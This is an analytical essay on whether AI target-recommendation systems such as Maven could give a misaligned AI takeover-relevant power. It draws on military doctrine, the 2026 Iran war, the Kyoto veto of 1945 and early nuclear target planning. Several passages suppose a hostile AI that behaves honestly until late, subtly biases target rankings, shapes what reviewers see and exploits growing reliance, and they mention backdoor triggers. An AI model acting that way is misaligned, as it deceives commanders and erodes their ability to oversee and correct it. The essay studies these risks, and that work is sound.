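# Could influence over military target lists give an AI the power to take over?

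## Target lists, AI recommendations and the meaning of takeover

A target list is a ranked list of places, objects and people from which an armed force chooses what to strike. Intelligence analysts and staff officers long compiled these lists themselves, using software for individual calculations such as the likely blast of a bomb. AI systems now do more of the work. They search satellite images, drone video and intercepted signals for possible targets, rank what they find and suggest a weapon for each. Each proposal is called a target recommendation. A human approver, usually an officer, must still consent before the strike.

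An AI system in that position gives advice but does not fire weapons. The question is whether a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its operators do not share and would not accept, could use its advice to gain power that matters for taking control of a state or of humanity. One view is that it could not, because each recommendation governs a local choice that commanders can reverse the next day. Another is that recommendations can shape a whole campaign, strain an alliance or push a conflict towards escalation, up to nuclear use. Few authors have asked exactly this question, and much of the relevant material comes from military doctrine, war reporting and research on loss of control over AI. Both views rest on assumptions about who decides what between the first sighting of a target and the strike.

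### From objective to strike

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into a cycle of six phases, which may overlap. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) uses the same six phases under slightly different names.

The cycle starts with objectives. The President and the secretary of defense give strategic guidance, and the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, turns it into targeting guidance. This sets the priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, the actions that forces may take and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. The depot matters only if acting against it would serve one of these objectives, such as halting the enemy's tanks.

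In the next step, target development, analysts study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defence or fuel supply, and look for the parts that each system cannot do without and cannot quickly repair. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say a target's real importance lies in its relation to the other targets in its system. The analysts open an electronic folder on the depot. If they run a high risk of misjudging what it is, or if civilians may use it too, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional because there would be too many targets for the agencies to vet them all. A validation board then checks the depot against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

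A depot that passes goes onto the joint target list, but nobody has yet decided to strike it. The commanders of the air, land and sea components nominate targets for a coming period, and staff merge the nominations into a draft list in order of priority. The draft may hold more targets than the available forces can hit, so staff draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. A lawful and useful target may therefore not be struck in that period because it ranks below the line.

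In the third phase, capabilities analysis, specialists called weaponeers choose a weapon suited to the depot's weak points, and certified analysts estimate the harm to civilians and their property. If the expected harm exceeds a limit set for the region, the secretary of defense or the President decides instead of the commander.

The commander then approves, rejects or amends the draft list. Normally the commander hears a summary of the plan and the reasons for the selection, but does not go through the folders. Component planners assign aircraft, missiles and sensors to each target and issue orders. In the fifth phase, the units plan their missions, confirm that the target is still what the analysts thought it was, and strike. The cycle ends with damage assessment, in which analysts judge the physical damage, the loss of function and the effect on the wider system, and recommend whether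 to strike again. Their recommendations inform the next list.

In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member governments, approves the rules of engagement and the "target sets", broad classes of connected targets within which a commander may choose. To strike outside those sets, a commander has to ask higher up the chain of command. Within them, NATO grants commanders "target engagement authority", the power to approve a strike, which they may delegate further down if their orders permit. Each government can also veto its own forces' part in a particular strike. On paper, an AI that tried to steer a NATO target list would therefore face more people with an independent right to refuse than it would inside a single national command.

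This process suits targets that stay in place, such as a depot. Doctrine calls it deliberate targeting, and the targets it produces are planned targets. A missile launcher on a truck can move, so it requires a faster process. Dynamic targeting handles targets that appear, or come within reach, during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours. Staff find the target, fix its position, track it, choose how to engage it, strike and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of care but accept that staff may know such a target in less detail before they strike. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, it can complete all these steps with a much shorter approval process. Some targets are so urgent or valuable that they may be classed as "time-sensitive", such as an enemy leader whose location staff have just learned. Only the joint force commander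 can make that designation. Whichever lower command post has the best information can then be given the power to strike. A misleading recommendation would get the least scrutiny in this faster process, because fewer people see the case and they have less time to review it.

Rules of engagement and the no-strike list limit what any approver may do. Rules of engagement are orders that fix when, where and against whom forces may use force. The no-strike list names hospitals, schools, cultural sites, the embassies of states outside the conflict and other things that law or those rules protect. A separate restricted target list holds valid targets with conditions attached, such as a ban on cluster munitions. In NATO, a commander who wants something taken off the no-strike list must ask the alliance's strategic headquarters. Both limits depend on what analysts believe a building to be. In February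 2026, a US missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, that had once been a military building. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports a preliminary assessment that US intelligence maps did not show the building had become a school.

### What Maven does in the cycle

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. It distinguishes decision support, which processes information and offers options, from autonomous weapons and from AI used in logistics or office work. Target recommendation is a form of decision support. Such software dates back to the 1970s, when it relied on complex decision trees. Machine learning has since replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns drawn from data. The difference between decision support and autonomous weapons matters for takeover because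 a hostile adviser would need someone to act on its advice, whereas a hostile drone swarm could act by itself.

The best-known current example is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that used computer vision to look for possible militant hideouts in drone footage. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Klare writes, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and drafted a plan of attack, including the line of attack and the munition. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders could identify a target and act on it in one system, where they had previously used eight or nine.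 Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, later quoted the Pentagon's AI chief as putting the number at "six, eight, ten". Officers who no longer consult several separate systems have fewer chances to notice when one conflicts with the others.

In late 2024 Maven gained a language model, Claude, from the US company Anthropic. Claude's role is less clear than much of the coverage suggests. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type (radar stations, missile batteries, senior commanders) and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (the US command responsible for the Middle East) describes a smaller role, drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*. In its description,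 Claude is an add-on that helps to coordinate Maven's other modules and does not directly recommend targets. Maven's tools for fusing data and assessing damage are older than any language model, which supports the view that Maven could run without one. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* is a fuller version of the same analysis, so it adds no independent confirmation, and it calls its own description of Maven's structure "somewhat speculative".

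The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Klare describes Maven and Claude together, while Defense One describes Claude alone, so both could be right. The difference still affects what a misaligned language model could do. If the model ranks targets, it can move one above or below the cut line. If it only coordinates and explains, it has to work through the wording of a summary or the order in which results appear. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise language models for this kind of work, in briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations. A model in this role would have less influence than one that ranks targets, but still some, because commanders base their decisions on briefings.

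The sources also differ, on a smaller point, about when Maven assesses damage. Defense One lists assessing strike damage as one of Maven's three core functions, along with generating targets and matching munitions to them. Forecast International describes assessing the damage from a *possible* strike, which would be a forecast made beforehand. Klare's account supports some role after the strike as well. If that is right, the same system helps propose a target and then helps judge whether striking it was worthwhile.

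Set beside the US doctrine, these descriptions give roughly the following division of labour.

| Phase | Who decides | What Maven reportedly contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | President and secretary of defense; joint force commander | Nothing reported |
| Target development | Validation board; joint force commander | Finds candidates in combined data; lists and ranks them |
| Capabilities analysis | Component commanders and their staffs; secretary or President for the most sensitive targets | Matches munitions to targets |
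| Commander's decision and assignment of forces | Joint force commander; component commanders | Suggests the best-placed unit and a course of action |
| Planning and strike | Component and unit commanders | Supplies lines of attack and munitions data |
| Damage assessment | Staff recommend; commander decides on further strikes | Reviews damage reports; drafts new lists |

As far as these sources show, people still set the war's objectives without Maven. They receive its output at every later stage, including when they find out how the war is going.

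The Iran war shows the volume such a process can handle. Klare cites a White House accounting of 8 April, by which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, though the commonly cited figure for the first 24 hours is about 1,000. Under two-fifths of the total fell into three categories, with more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 targets in the industrial base. Stanley credits Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets, as Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The figure in that headline is double the number of users in January, and the Marine Corps has since opened the system to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

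Military staffs build databases of thousands of possible targets before a war starts, and the published totals do not separate targets that Maven proposed from those that analysts had already listed. Pentagon policy also still requires humans to select every target, according to Defense One. The 13,000 figure therefore can't be treated as the number of targets an AI chose, but the totals do show that lists of this length pass through a system like Maven within weeks.

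### What would count as a takeover

Suppose Maven, or a successor, ranks a bridge above the fuel depot on tomorrow's draft target list, and the commander approves the bridge as a result. The system has exercised influence because it changed a decision that belonged to someone else. The commander still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and it may lie with whoever holds the information. Real authority could pass to the system even while humans sign every order.

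A takeover occurs when one or more AI systems gain decisive control, meaning control over a state or over humanity that people can no longer reverse. Nothing described so far meets that definition. A commander who usually accepts a machine's ranking has given up some real authority over strikes, but can ignore the next ranking, and the government can replace the commander or the machine. Takeover-relevant power, which lies between this kind of influence and decisive control, is any capacity that materially raises an AI's chance of gaining decisive control, either alone or as a step toward further power.

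The question of whether influence over target lists could give an AI the power to take over has at least three meanings, and an argument that settles one may not settle the others. Here, *T* stands for a takeover and *L* for a hostile AI's influence over target lists.

- **Sufficiency:** the influence is enough by itself, so that P(*T* | *L*) is close to 1 with no further powers added.
- **Necessity:** no takeover happens without it, so that P(*T* | not *L*) is close to 0.
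- **Contribution:** it raises the odds, so that P(*T* | *L*) exceeds P(*T* | not *L*) by a margin worth caring about.

Influence over target lists is not sufficient for a takeover if the AI needs even one thing that a list cannot supply, such as forces that will obey it or a way to stop people from switching it off. Nor is it necessary if there is even one plausible route that bypasses targeting, and writers on AI risk describe several, including engineered pandemics. The narrower claim that a takeover through conventional war would have to involve target selection is harder to dismiss.

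Most of the disagreement is about whether influence over target lists would contribute to a takeover. Almost any influence over something important changes the odds slightly, so it is easy to show some contribution, and the size of that contribution matters. It should be measured against an equally capable hostile AI in another job, such as scheduling military transport. If that AI would be just as likely to take over, influence over target lists adds nothing to the risk.

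An AI could do great harm through bad recommendations without coming close to taking over, so takeover should be placed on a scale with lesser failures. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers such a scale. It reviews 130 works and finds 40 scenarios of loss of control, 12 of them concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. It rates those 12 by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt, which depends both on stopping the AI from doing more and on halting the process it has already started.

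From these they derive three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage or suffering and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard example. The threshold between the first two is about $1.4 billion of economic loss. In 2011, US agencies set $1 billion as the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation.

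The scale is useful, with some reservations. The team used one estimate of economic cost for both measures in each scenario, so their chart cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or mild but lasting. The least costly of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion, so the chart has no example of the lowest degree. Only one scenario falls under large-scale war. The most important limitation for the subject of takeover is that Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is so uncertain. A world in which everyone is alive but no one can overrule the machines is a takeover by the definition above, yet their method cannot place it on the scale. Persistence still captures the relevant part of it, because decisive control is by definition control that people cannot interrupt.

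The two measures can differ widely when applied to target lists. A strike on the wrong building can kill hundreds of people, but its persistence is low if officers can take the system offline that afternoon and no further harm follows. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. In that sense, a choice of target is "reversible" if people can still stop what it started, even if they can't undo the deaths and damage so far. A small error that set off a war nobody could stop would score far higher on persistence, even if the AI that made the recommendation had been switched off on the first day.

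## The case that target lists control only local, reversible choices

A sceptic can grant that AI systems now influence thousands of strikes and still deny that this brings any of them closer to a takeover. Few people have made that argument in full, but defence scholars, computer scientists and army officers have argued for parts of it. Put together, the case has six premises:

1. Political leaders and commanders set the aims of a war, and a target list only serves them.
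2. Each entry on the list affects one place for a short time.
3. Validation, legal review and approval stand between the list and the strike.
4. Enemies adapt and planners find substitutes, so single choices wash out.
5. People can correct the system or switch it off.
6. A system that recommends targets owns no forces, money or followers.

If the sixth premise is true, influence over target lists is not enough by itself for an AI to take over. To show that this influence wouldn't meaningfully help a takeover either, the sceptic also needs the other premises, because an AI might use it to gain forces or followers later.

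### Who sets the aims

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) is the main theoretical support for the first premise. A Georgia Tech summary of the article divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction estimates what is or will be true, while judgement determines what is worth doing about it. Machine learning has made prediction easier, which makes good data and clear judgement more valuable. Both are often scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect armed forces that rely more on AI to depend more on people. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* gives the example of an AI that predicts rain, when a person must still decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

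The same example shows how a dishonest forecaster could exploit this division. Suppose getting wet would bother someone five times as much as carrying an umbrella, so carrying it makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. If the true chance is 15% and the forecaster reports 25%, the person takes the umbrella, although their preferences haven't changed. A hostile targeting system could likewise overstate the chance that hitting a fuel depot would halt the enemy's tanks. The commander's aim would still limit the system, because every proposal would have to look useful for the war the commander was trying to fight. The first premise would fail if leaders began to revise their aims to fit the targets and results the system showed them.

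King (2024), in *Digital Targeting*, reaches a similar view from military practice. He argues that scholars have paid too much attention to autonomous drone swarms, while armed forces have mostly used AI to process data for intelligence and targeting. One of his two cases is US support for Ukraine in 2022, when the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used AI to help find Russian targets. The other is mass COVID testing in Liverpool in late 2020, which a British Army brigade of about 2,000 soldiers helped to run. Its commander wanted to know where the virus was, where his troops were and where they needed to be. His staff first put test sites in obvious places where the council had agreed access. They soon found this inadequate, so they mapped population density to choose better sites, then used traces of the virus in waste water to find clusters of infection. King gives most of the credit to the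 soldiers, health officials and academics who worked together, and less to the software.

The waste-water data left out large parts of the city, including Everton, so it also affected where the brigade could look. Pfaff (2026) argues more generally in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, that commanders with AI support still make the judgements and choose the course of action, but the AI shapes what they see, notice and find plausible. King's Liverpool case is good evidence that people can keep control of the questions, but weaker evidence about a hostile system, since nothing in Liverpool was trying to mislead the brigade.

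### Trials with military staffs

Sceptics can also point to language models' poor results in operational planning, which links battles into a campaign. They can argue that a model that can't plan a campaign should struggle to subvert one. In late May 2025, the Army War College used Donovan, Scale AI's generative AI system, in a week-long classified war game. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that Donovan guessed at movement times instead of calculating them, lacked geospatial reasoning, and could recall earlier exchanges only if users managed its memory.

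In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two more exercises from that summer. On 1 July 2025, Army strategists in training wrote policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the scenario had not mentioned. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, meaning it cannot form a hypothesis about something without precedent. The exercise is weak evidence for this, since the students missed Taiwan too. Pfaff, also at the War College, considers AI particularly useful for *supporting* abductive reasoning. In his example, a model flags an odd spacing of enemy vehicles and then helps soldiers test possible explanations.

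On 18 July, a team of officers in a Pacific war game asked Donovan, a system running OpenAI's GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan ignored limits on resources, and the officers took half an hour to realise it. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, but the episode is a problem for the sceptic because the officers followed the model even though it planned badly.

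GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models, several generations later, can write and run code to calculate a movement time. Purpose-built planning tools had already overtaken some of Donovan's results by autumn 2025. In the second of three US Air Force experiments that year, AI tools produced ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes a general who said that some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather. But the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that the software was as accurate as humans.

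The third experiment began in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tools' plans were viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. The figures come from the Air Force's own public affairs staff and compare the best software with typical human performance. Even so, the tools accounted for fuel, timing and routes, including the kinds of calculation Donovan had guessed at.

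Results with general language models have been more mixed. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an exercise at the Army's staff college in November 2025 in which AI helped novice planners apply doctrine more deeply. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division took language models into a large exercise in Louisiana. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, did not use them to develop courses of action because, he said, they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The brigade used AI instead to analyse its mission, draft orders and process more than 25,000 reports in ten days, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). Bell's officers made the plan themselves, using information that AI had processed.

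Sceptics should therefore put little weight on AI being a poor planner, because that weakness is shrinking and an AI capable enough to attempt a takeover would probably not have it. A stronger argument is that commanders can choose to leave planning to humans, as Bell did, though this protects them only as long as they keep doing so.

### One place at a time

The second premise fits an ordinary target well. If aircraft burn a fuel depot, the enemy's tanks may run short of fuel for days or weeks, until more arrives from elsewhere. By then the commander has a new list. A bad recommendation wastes a strike or kills people who should have lived, but it does not force anyone to repeat the mistake.

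The law of war also applies to strikes one by one. For each, an attacker has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, points out that this test doesn't cover the total harm. He writes that AI tools helped Israel go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. With so many more targets, civilian deaths can rise sharply even if every strike passes the legal test. So what is true of each entry may not be true of the whole list. The premise would also fail if a single strike could set off something that nobody could stop.

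### The veto on Kyoto

The third premise depends on people rejecting bad targets. The best-known case of a senior official doing so dates from 1945, before computers proposed targets.

The Target Committee of the Manhattan Project, the US atomic bomb programme, first met on 27 April 1945 to choose Japanese cities to bomb. *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (Derry and Ramsey, 1945) sets out the criteria discussed at the second meeting, on 10 and 11 May. A target had to be important, lie in an urban area more than three miles across, be vulnerable to blast, and be likely to escape other bombing until August. Kyoto came first, ahead of Hiroshima, Yokohama, Kokura and Niigata. It had about a million people and several war factories, and the committee thought that the residents of an intellectual centre would better appreciate the weapon's significance.

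On 30 May, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson which cities he had in mind. By then the list was down to Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata, according to Writers in Kyoto's *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (2025). Groves preferred Kyoto because its size would leave no doubt about the bomb's effects. Stimson, who knew the city from his visits in 1926 and 1929, said he didn't want it bombed.

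Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind. In July, while Stimson was at the Potsdam conference in Germany, George Harrison telegraphed him that all his military advisers on the operation still favoured "your pet city", Kyoto, and wanted the bomber crew to be free to choose it on the day (*Department of the Army Files*). Stimson refused again and won President Truman's agreement. The final order named Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata and Nagasaki. Stimson personally approved it, and Truman never signed it (Malloy 2009, *Four Days in May*).

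Here a veto from above overrode nearly unanimous advice that the experts repeated for weeks. But Stimson had advantages that few approvers have now. He had visited Kyoto, so he did not depend on the committee to describe it. He also had only three or four targets to consider, and about eight weeks between his first objection and the final order. At the Iran war's early average of about 340 targets a day, a commander who spent four minutes on each would need almost 23 hours to review one day's list. Commanders delegate much of this work, but their subordinates are just as unlikely to have visited each building.

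High rank did not guarantee understanding either. Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one", though civilians made up most of the population of every city on the list.

A veto also works only on the options that reach the person who holds it. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) describes AI-enabled workflows that determine which options a commander sees. If a hostile system chose what the reviewers saw, or supplied the evidence they used to check it, several separate approvals could fail together, which would defeat the third premise.

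Stimson's reasons also count against the second premise. He told Truman that destroying Kyoto might leave the Japanese so bitter that they would side with the Soviet Union rather than the United States after the war. His prediction can't be checked because the strike never happened, but if he was right, one entry on a target list could have affected an alliance for decades.

### Adaptation and substitution

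Removing Kyoto from the target list did not reduce the number of cities that the United States was prepared to destroy. Nagasaki was added only in late July, and on 9 August the crew bombed it as their second choice after failing to get a clear view of Kokura. The change decided which city's people would live, but for the campaign it was a substitution. This is the pattern the fourth premise predicts, in which planners who lose one target usually have another that serves the same purpose.

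Enemies also change the result by moving their launchers, repairing bridges and finding new routes. Sullivan quotes a saying among commanders that "the enemy gets a vote". An AI that hoped to turn a series of strikes into political power would have to predict those responses and the further responses they provoked. Wilcox and Metcalf cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to add uncertainty and friction to war. A hostile system would face the same confusion as the generals it advised, which makes a long and precise scheme implausible.

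The system might not need a precise plan, because a consistent bias would not cancel out over thousands of choices the way random errors tend to. If the system proposed both the first target and its substitute, then revised its list after seeing how the enemy responded, it could correct its course as the war went on. The fourth premise depends on planners having a source of substitutes that the system does not control.

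### Switching it off

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted "governability" as one of its principles for AI. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* explains that this principle requires developers to include ways to deactivate a system. If officers find that a model has been misleading them, they can stop using it and return to older methods.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a broader reason to expect people to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it. They expect people and organisations to keep control even of advanced AI, and this control to make up a growing share of human work. The methods they propose include auditing, circuit breakers that halt a system, and "least privilege",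 the rule that a system should get only the access it needs for its task.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives the sceptic limited help with target lists. They reject "superintelligent" AI, as usually conceived, as an incoherent idea, so anyone who expects such systems will not accept their starting point. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their view that control can be enough without alignment (giving the AI the right aims). Sullivan points out that they also treat military AI as an exception that needs separate analysis. He argues that the factors that usually slow adoption are weaker in war, because rivalry rewards whoever moves first, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the burden of failure, and secrecy hides mistakes. He quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy, which tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is riskier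 than "imperfect alignment". Maven's rapid spread in 2026 also seems at odds with the change over decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue for investing in resilience rather than restricting AI on the basis of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated. For target lists, that approach depends on someone noticing the harm while it can still be undone.

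The fifth premise would therefore fail if the influence went unnoticed. It would also fail if an armed force could no longer fight without the system. Pfaff cites a 2024 study of the XVIII Airborne Corps, whose fire support staff used AI to do a job with 20 people that had taken many more during the Iraq War. A force that has cut its staff this way can still turn the software off, but it may not have enough trained people to do the work by hand immediately.

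### Owning nothing

The sixth premise depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between an AI's capability and its power. A system may be excellent at finding missile launchers and still be unable to pay anyone or order a battalion to move. If the commander stops listening to it, it has no troops to send against them. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, a Military.com article, finds no evidence that a single AI system controls US military operations, and describes the current systems as fragmented and built for particular missions. To take over, a hostile model in one of these systems would have to turn its users' trust into power it could keep after they opposed it.

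Separate systems can still share a model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, according to Sullivan, and it has since given frontier AI tools to millions of personnel. The Belfer Center says smaller states can license models from the same few companies instead of building their own. The sixth premise, which describes the recommender's job, would fail if copies of the same model worked together and also held jobs with control over troops, money or what the public hears.

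## The case that target lists can shape wars and the states that fight them

Air power theorists have long doubted that the aims of a war are as separate from the list of things to hit as the sceptic assumes. John Warden, a US Air Force colonel whose ideas influenced the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, pictured an enemy as five rings. Leaders sat at the centre, surrounded by essentials such as electricity and fuel, then transport, the population and, on the outside, the forces in the field. Warden thought planning an air war largely meant deciding which rings to hit and in what order. The strategist Colin Gray rejected the idea that air strategy is only about choosing targets. But he argued that every military action is tactical when forces carry it out and strategic in its consequences, so on his account the choice of targets always has a strategic side.

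Suppose a government tells its commander to force an enemy army out of a neighbouring province. One staff ranks bridges and fuel depots near the front highest, while another prefers power stations and ministries in the capital. Both lists serve the order, but striking the capital turns a war over a province into an attack on a government. An AI that consistently scored power stations a little above bridges could push the campaign towards such an attack while the stated objective stayed the same. The commander's guidance limits this because it sets priorities before anyone ranks targets, and more exact guidance leaves less room for the ranking to alter the campaign.

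### Advice that narrows the choice

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, agree with King that autonomous weapons get too much attention, and add that other uses of AI "might be more influential". Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, explain that decision support software, which only advises, can contribute to several phases of targeting, whereas an autonomous weapon works only in the phase when forces carry out a mission. A hostile AI would therefore have more places to intervene through decision support than through a weapon, though it would still need someone to act on its advice. Blanchard and Bruun warn that people who rely on the system too heavily may come to approve its advice passively.

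In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support systems. In their example, an analyst asks for targets and receives a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. When the chosen target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only forces already in position. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast and revises its estimate of civilian harm. The officers and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians. They still decide, but the options and estimates all come from the system, so the memo says it structures the decision "before the human enters it".

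The British defence institute RUSI similarly warns in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* (2026) that when people and machines depend on each other but work at different paces, the technology may end up driving human decisions.

These researchers worry about error, bias, weak accountability and escalation rather than takeover. Rosen and Anderson-Samways come closest, because they include misalignment among the ways a system could fail. A system might learn to favour low-value targets that are easy to confirm, or an adversary might tamper with it so that a trigger makes it target allied forces. They fear such failures could lead to misidentified targets, more civilian deaths and unintended escalation.

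### Influence that grows in steps

A more modest argument is that influence over a target list, though not decisive, could help a hostile system gain wider influence. The system would begin by giving good advice, since officers would replace it if its advice were poor. As its record improved, they would check its work less. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a feedback loop in which people hand over more of their reasoning as the system becomes more capable, and gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves. The armed force would then come to depend on the system. RUSI says that removing Claude from US defence systems means disentangling assets, personnel and knowledge, which is much harder than unplugging a model. Finally, commanders who trusted the system to rank targets might let it do more, such as assigning forces.

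Rosen and Anderson-Samways present overreliance as a threat to good decisions. The idea that a hostile AI could exploit it to gain wider authority is an inference from their account. Maven's history gives this inference some support, since the programme went from searching drone footage in 2017 to drafting plans of attack in 2026. But officials and engineers widened its role by adding new software, not by giving one model more authority.

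The steps can be written as a product. Let *A* be some wider authority, and keep *T* for a takeover and *L* for a hostile AI's influence over target lists. If that influence affects the chance of a takeover only by helping the AI to obtain *A*, then

P(*T* | *L*) − P(*T* | not *L*) = [P(*A* | *L*) − P(*A* | not *L*)] × [P(*T* | *A*) − P(*T* | not *A*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that a good record in targeting raises the AI's chance of gaining the authority from 10% to 30%, and that the authority raises the chance of a takeover from 1% to 6%. The record then adds 0.20 × 0.05, or one percentage point, to the chance of a takeover. It adds nothing if the AI would have been just as likely to gain the authority from a job in transport scheduling, or if the authority would not make a takeover more likely. To reject the argument, someone would have to show that at least one of these two increases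 is very small.

The argument is hard to test because a hostile system would behave like an honest one until late in the process. Years of accurate recommendations would be evidence of skill, but only weak evidence of loyalty. There is, however, a long record of what happened when a government let one staff of human experts compile its most important target list.

### The list in Omaha

In 1956 Strategic Air Command, which ran the US Air Force's nuclear bombers, prepared a list of targets for a possible war in 1959 as part of an "Atomic Weapons Requirements Study". The National Security Archive (2015), a research institute, published the declassified study. Its title shows that target lists were linked early on to the question of how many weapons to buy.

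In August 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates proposed a single National Strategic Target List for all the services, with every attack on those targets governed by one war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster* encloses a draft order explaining that the Joint Staff in Washington lacked the people and equipment to do the work, but the head of Strategic Air Command could do it. That commander, General Thomas Power, became Director of Strategic Target Planning while keeping his command, and set up a staff near Omaha, Nebraska. His new post carried no command authority, but he could settle disputes between commanders over tactics and the use of forces so that the plan could be finished, as long as he pointed out those disputes to the Joint Chiefs when they reviewed it.

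Gates's draft also set the damage standards used to calculate how many weapons the targets required. Planners had to achieve a 90% probability of severely damaging nuclear forces, major government control centres, and half the industrial floor space in major cities. A stricter standard can require many more weapons. If one weapon has a 60% chance of reaching and destroying its target, *n* weapons will destroy it with probability 1 − 0.4ⁿ. Two weapons give 84% and three give about 94%. A 90% standard therefore requires one more weapon per target than an 80% standard, or 1,000 more weapons for 1,000 targets. These figures are only an illustration, but the first plan did assign about three weapons to each target. According to the National Security Archive, a full pre-emptive strike would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets. A city the size of Nagasaki would have received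 three 80-kiloton weapons, with a combined yield about 11 times that of the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in 1945.

The planners also exceeded their instructions. Gates's draft required at least a 75% chance that the necessary weapons would reach the point of release. According to the staff's own declassified histories, the average in the first plan was 85%, which raised the number of weapons required (Burr 2007, *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill*).

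Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to examine the method in November 1960. The briefers stressed its objectivity and use of computers. Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that so many steps relied on human judgement that the computer scoring was of very secondary importance. The staff had even used judgement to redo two important parts of the computer's work. He still thought the plan was the best available and should take effect. But he warned that if planners later applied the method to the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, it could produce "evidence" that the country had too few weapons.

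Senior officials approved the plan in Omaha on 1 and 2 December. In *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*, Admiral Burke, the head of the Navy, who had opposed Power's appointment, wrote that they relied on Power's briefing and did not study the plan, and that the target list was not yet available. He told his officers that the list was probably too long, and that its size would largely determine future force levels and affect which weapons the country bought. He also explained that the staff had scored military and urban targets on two scales that could not be combined mathematically, so it invented a third, which he called arbitrary.

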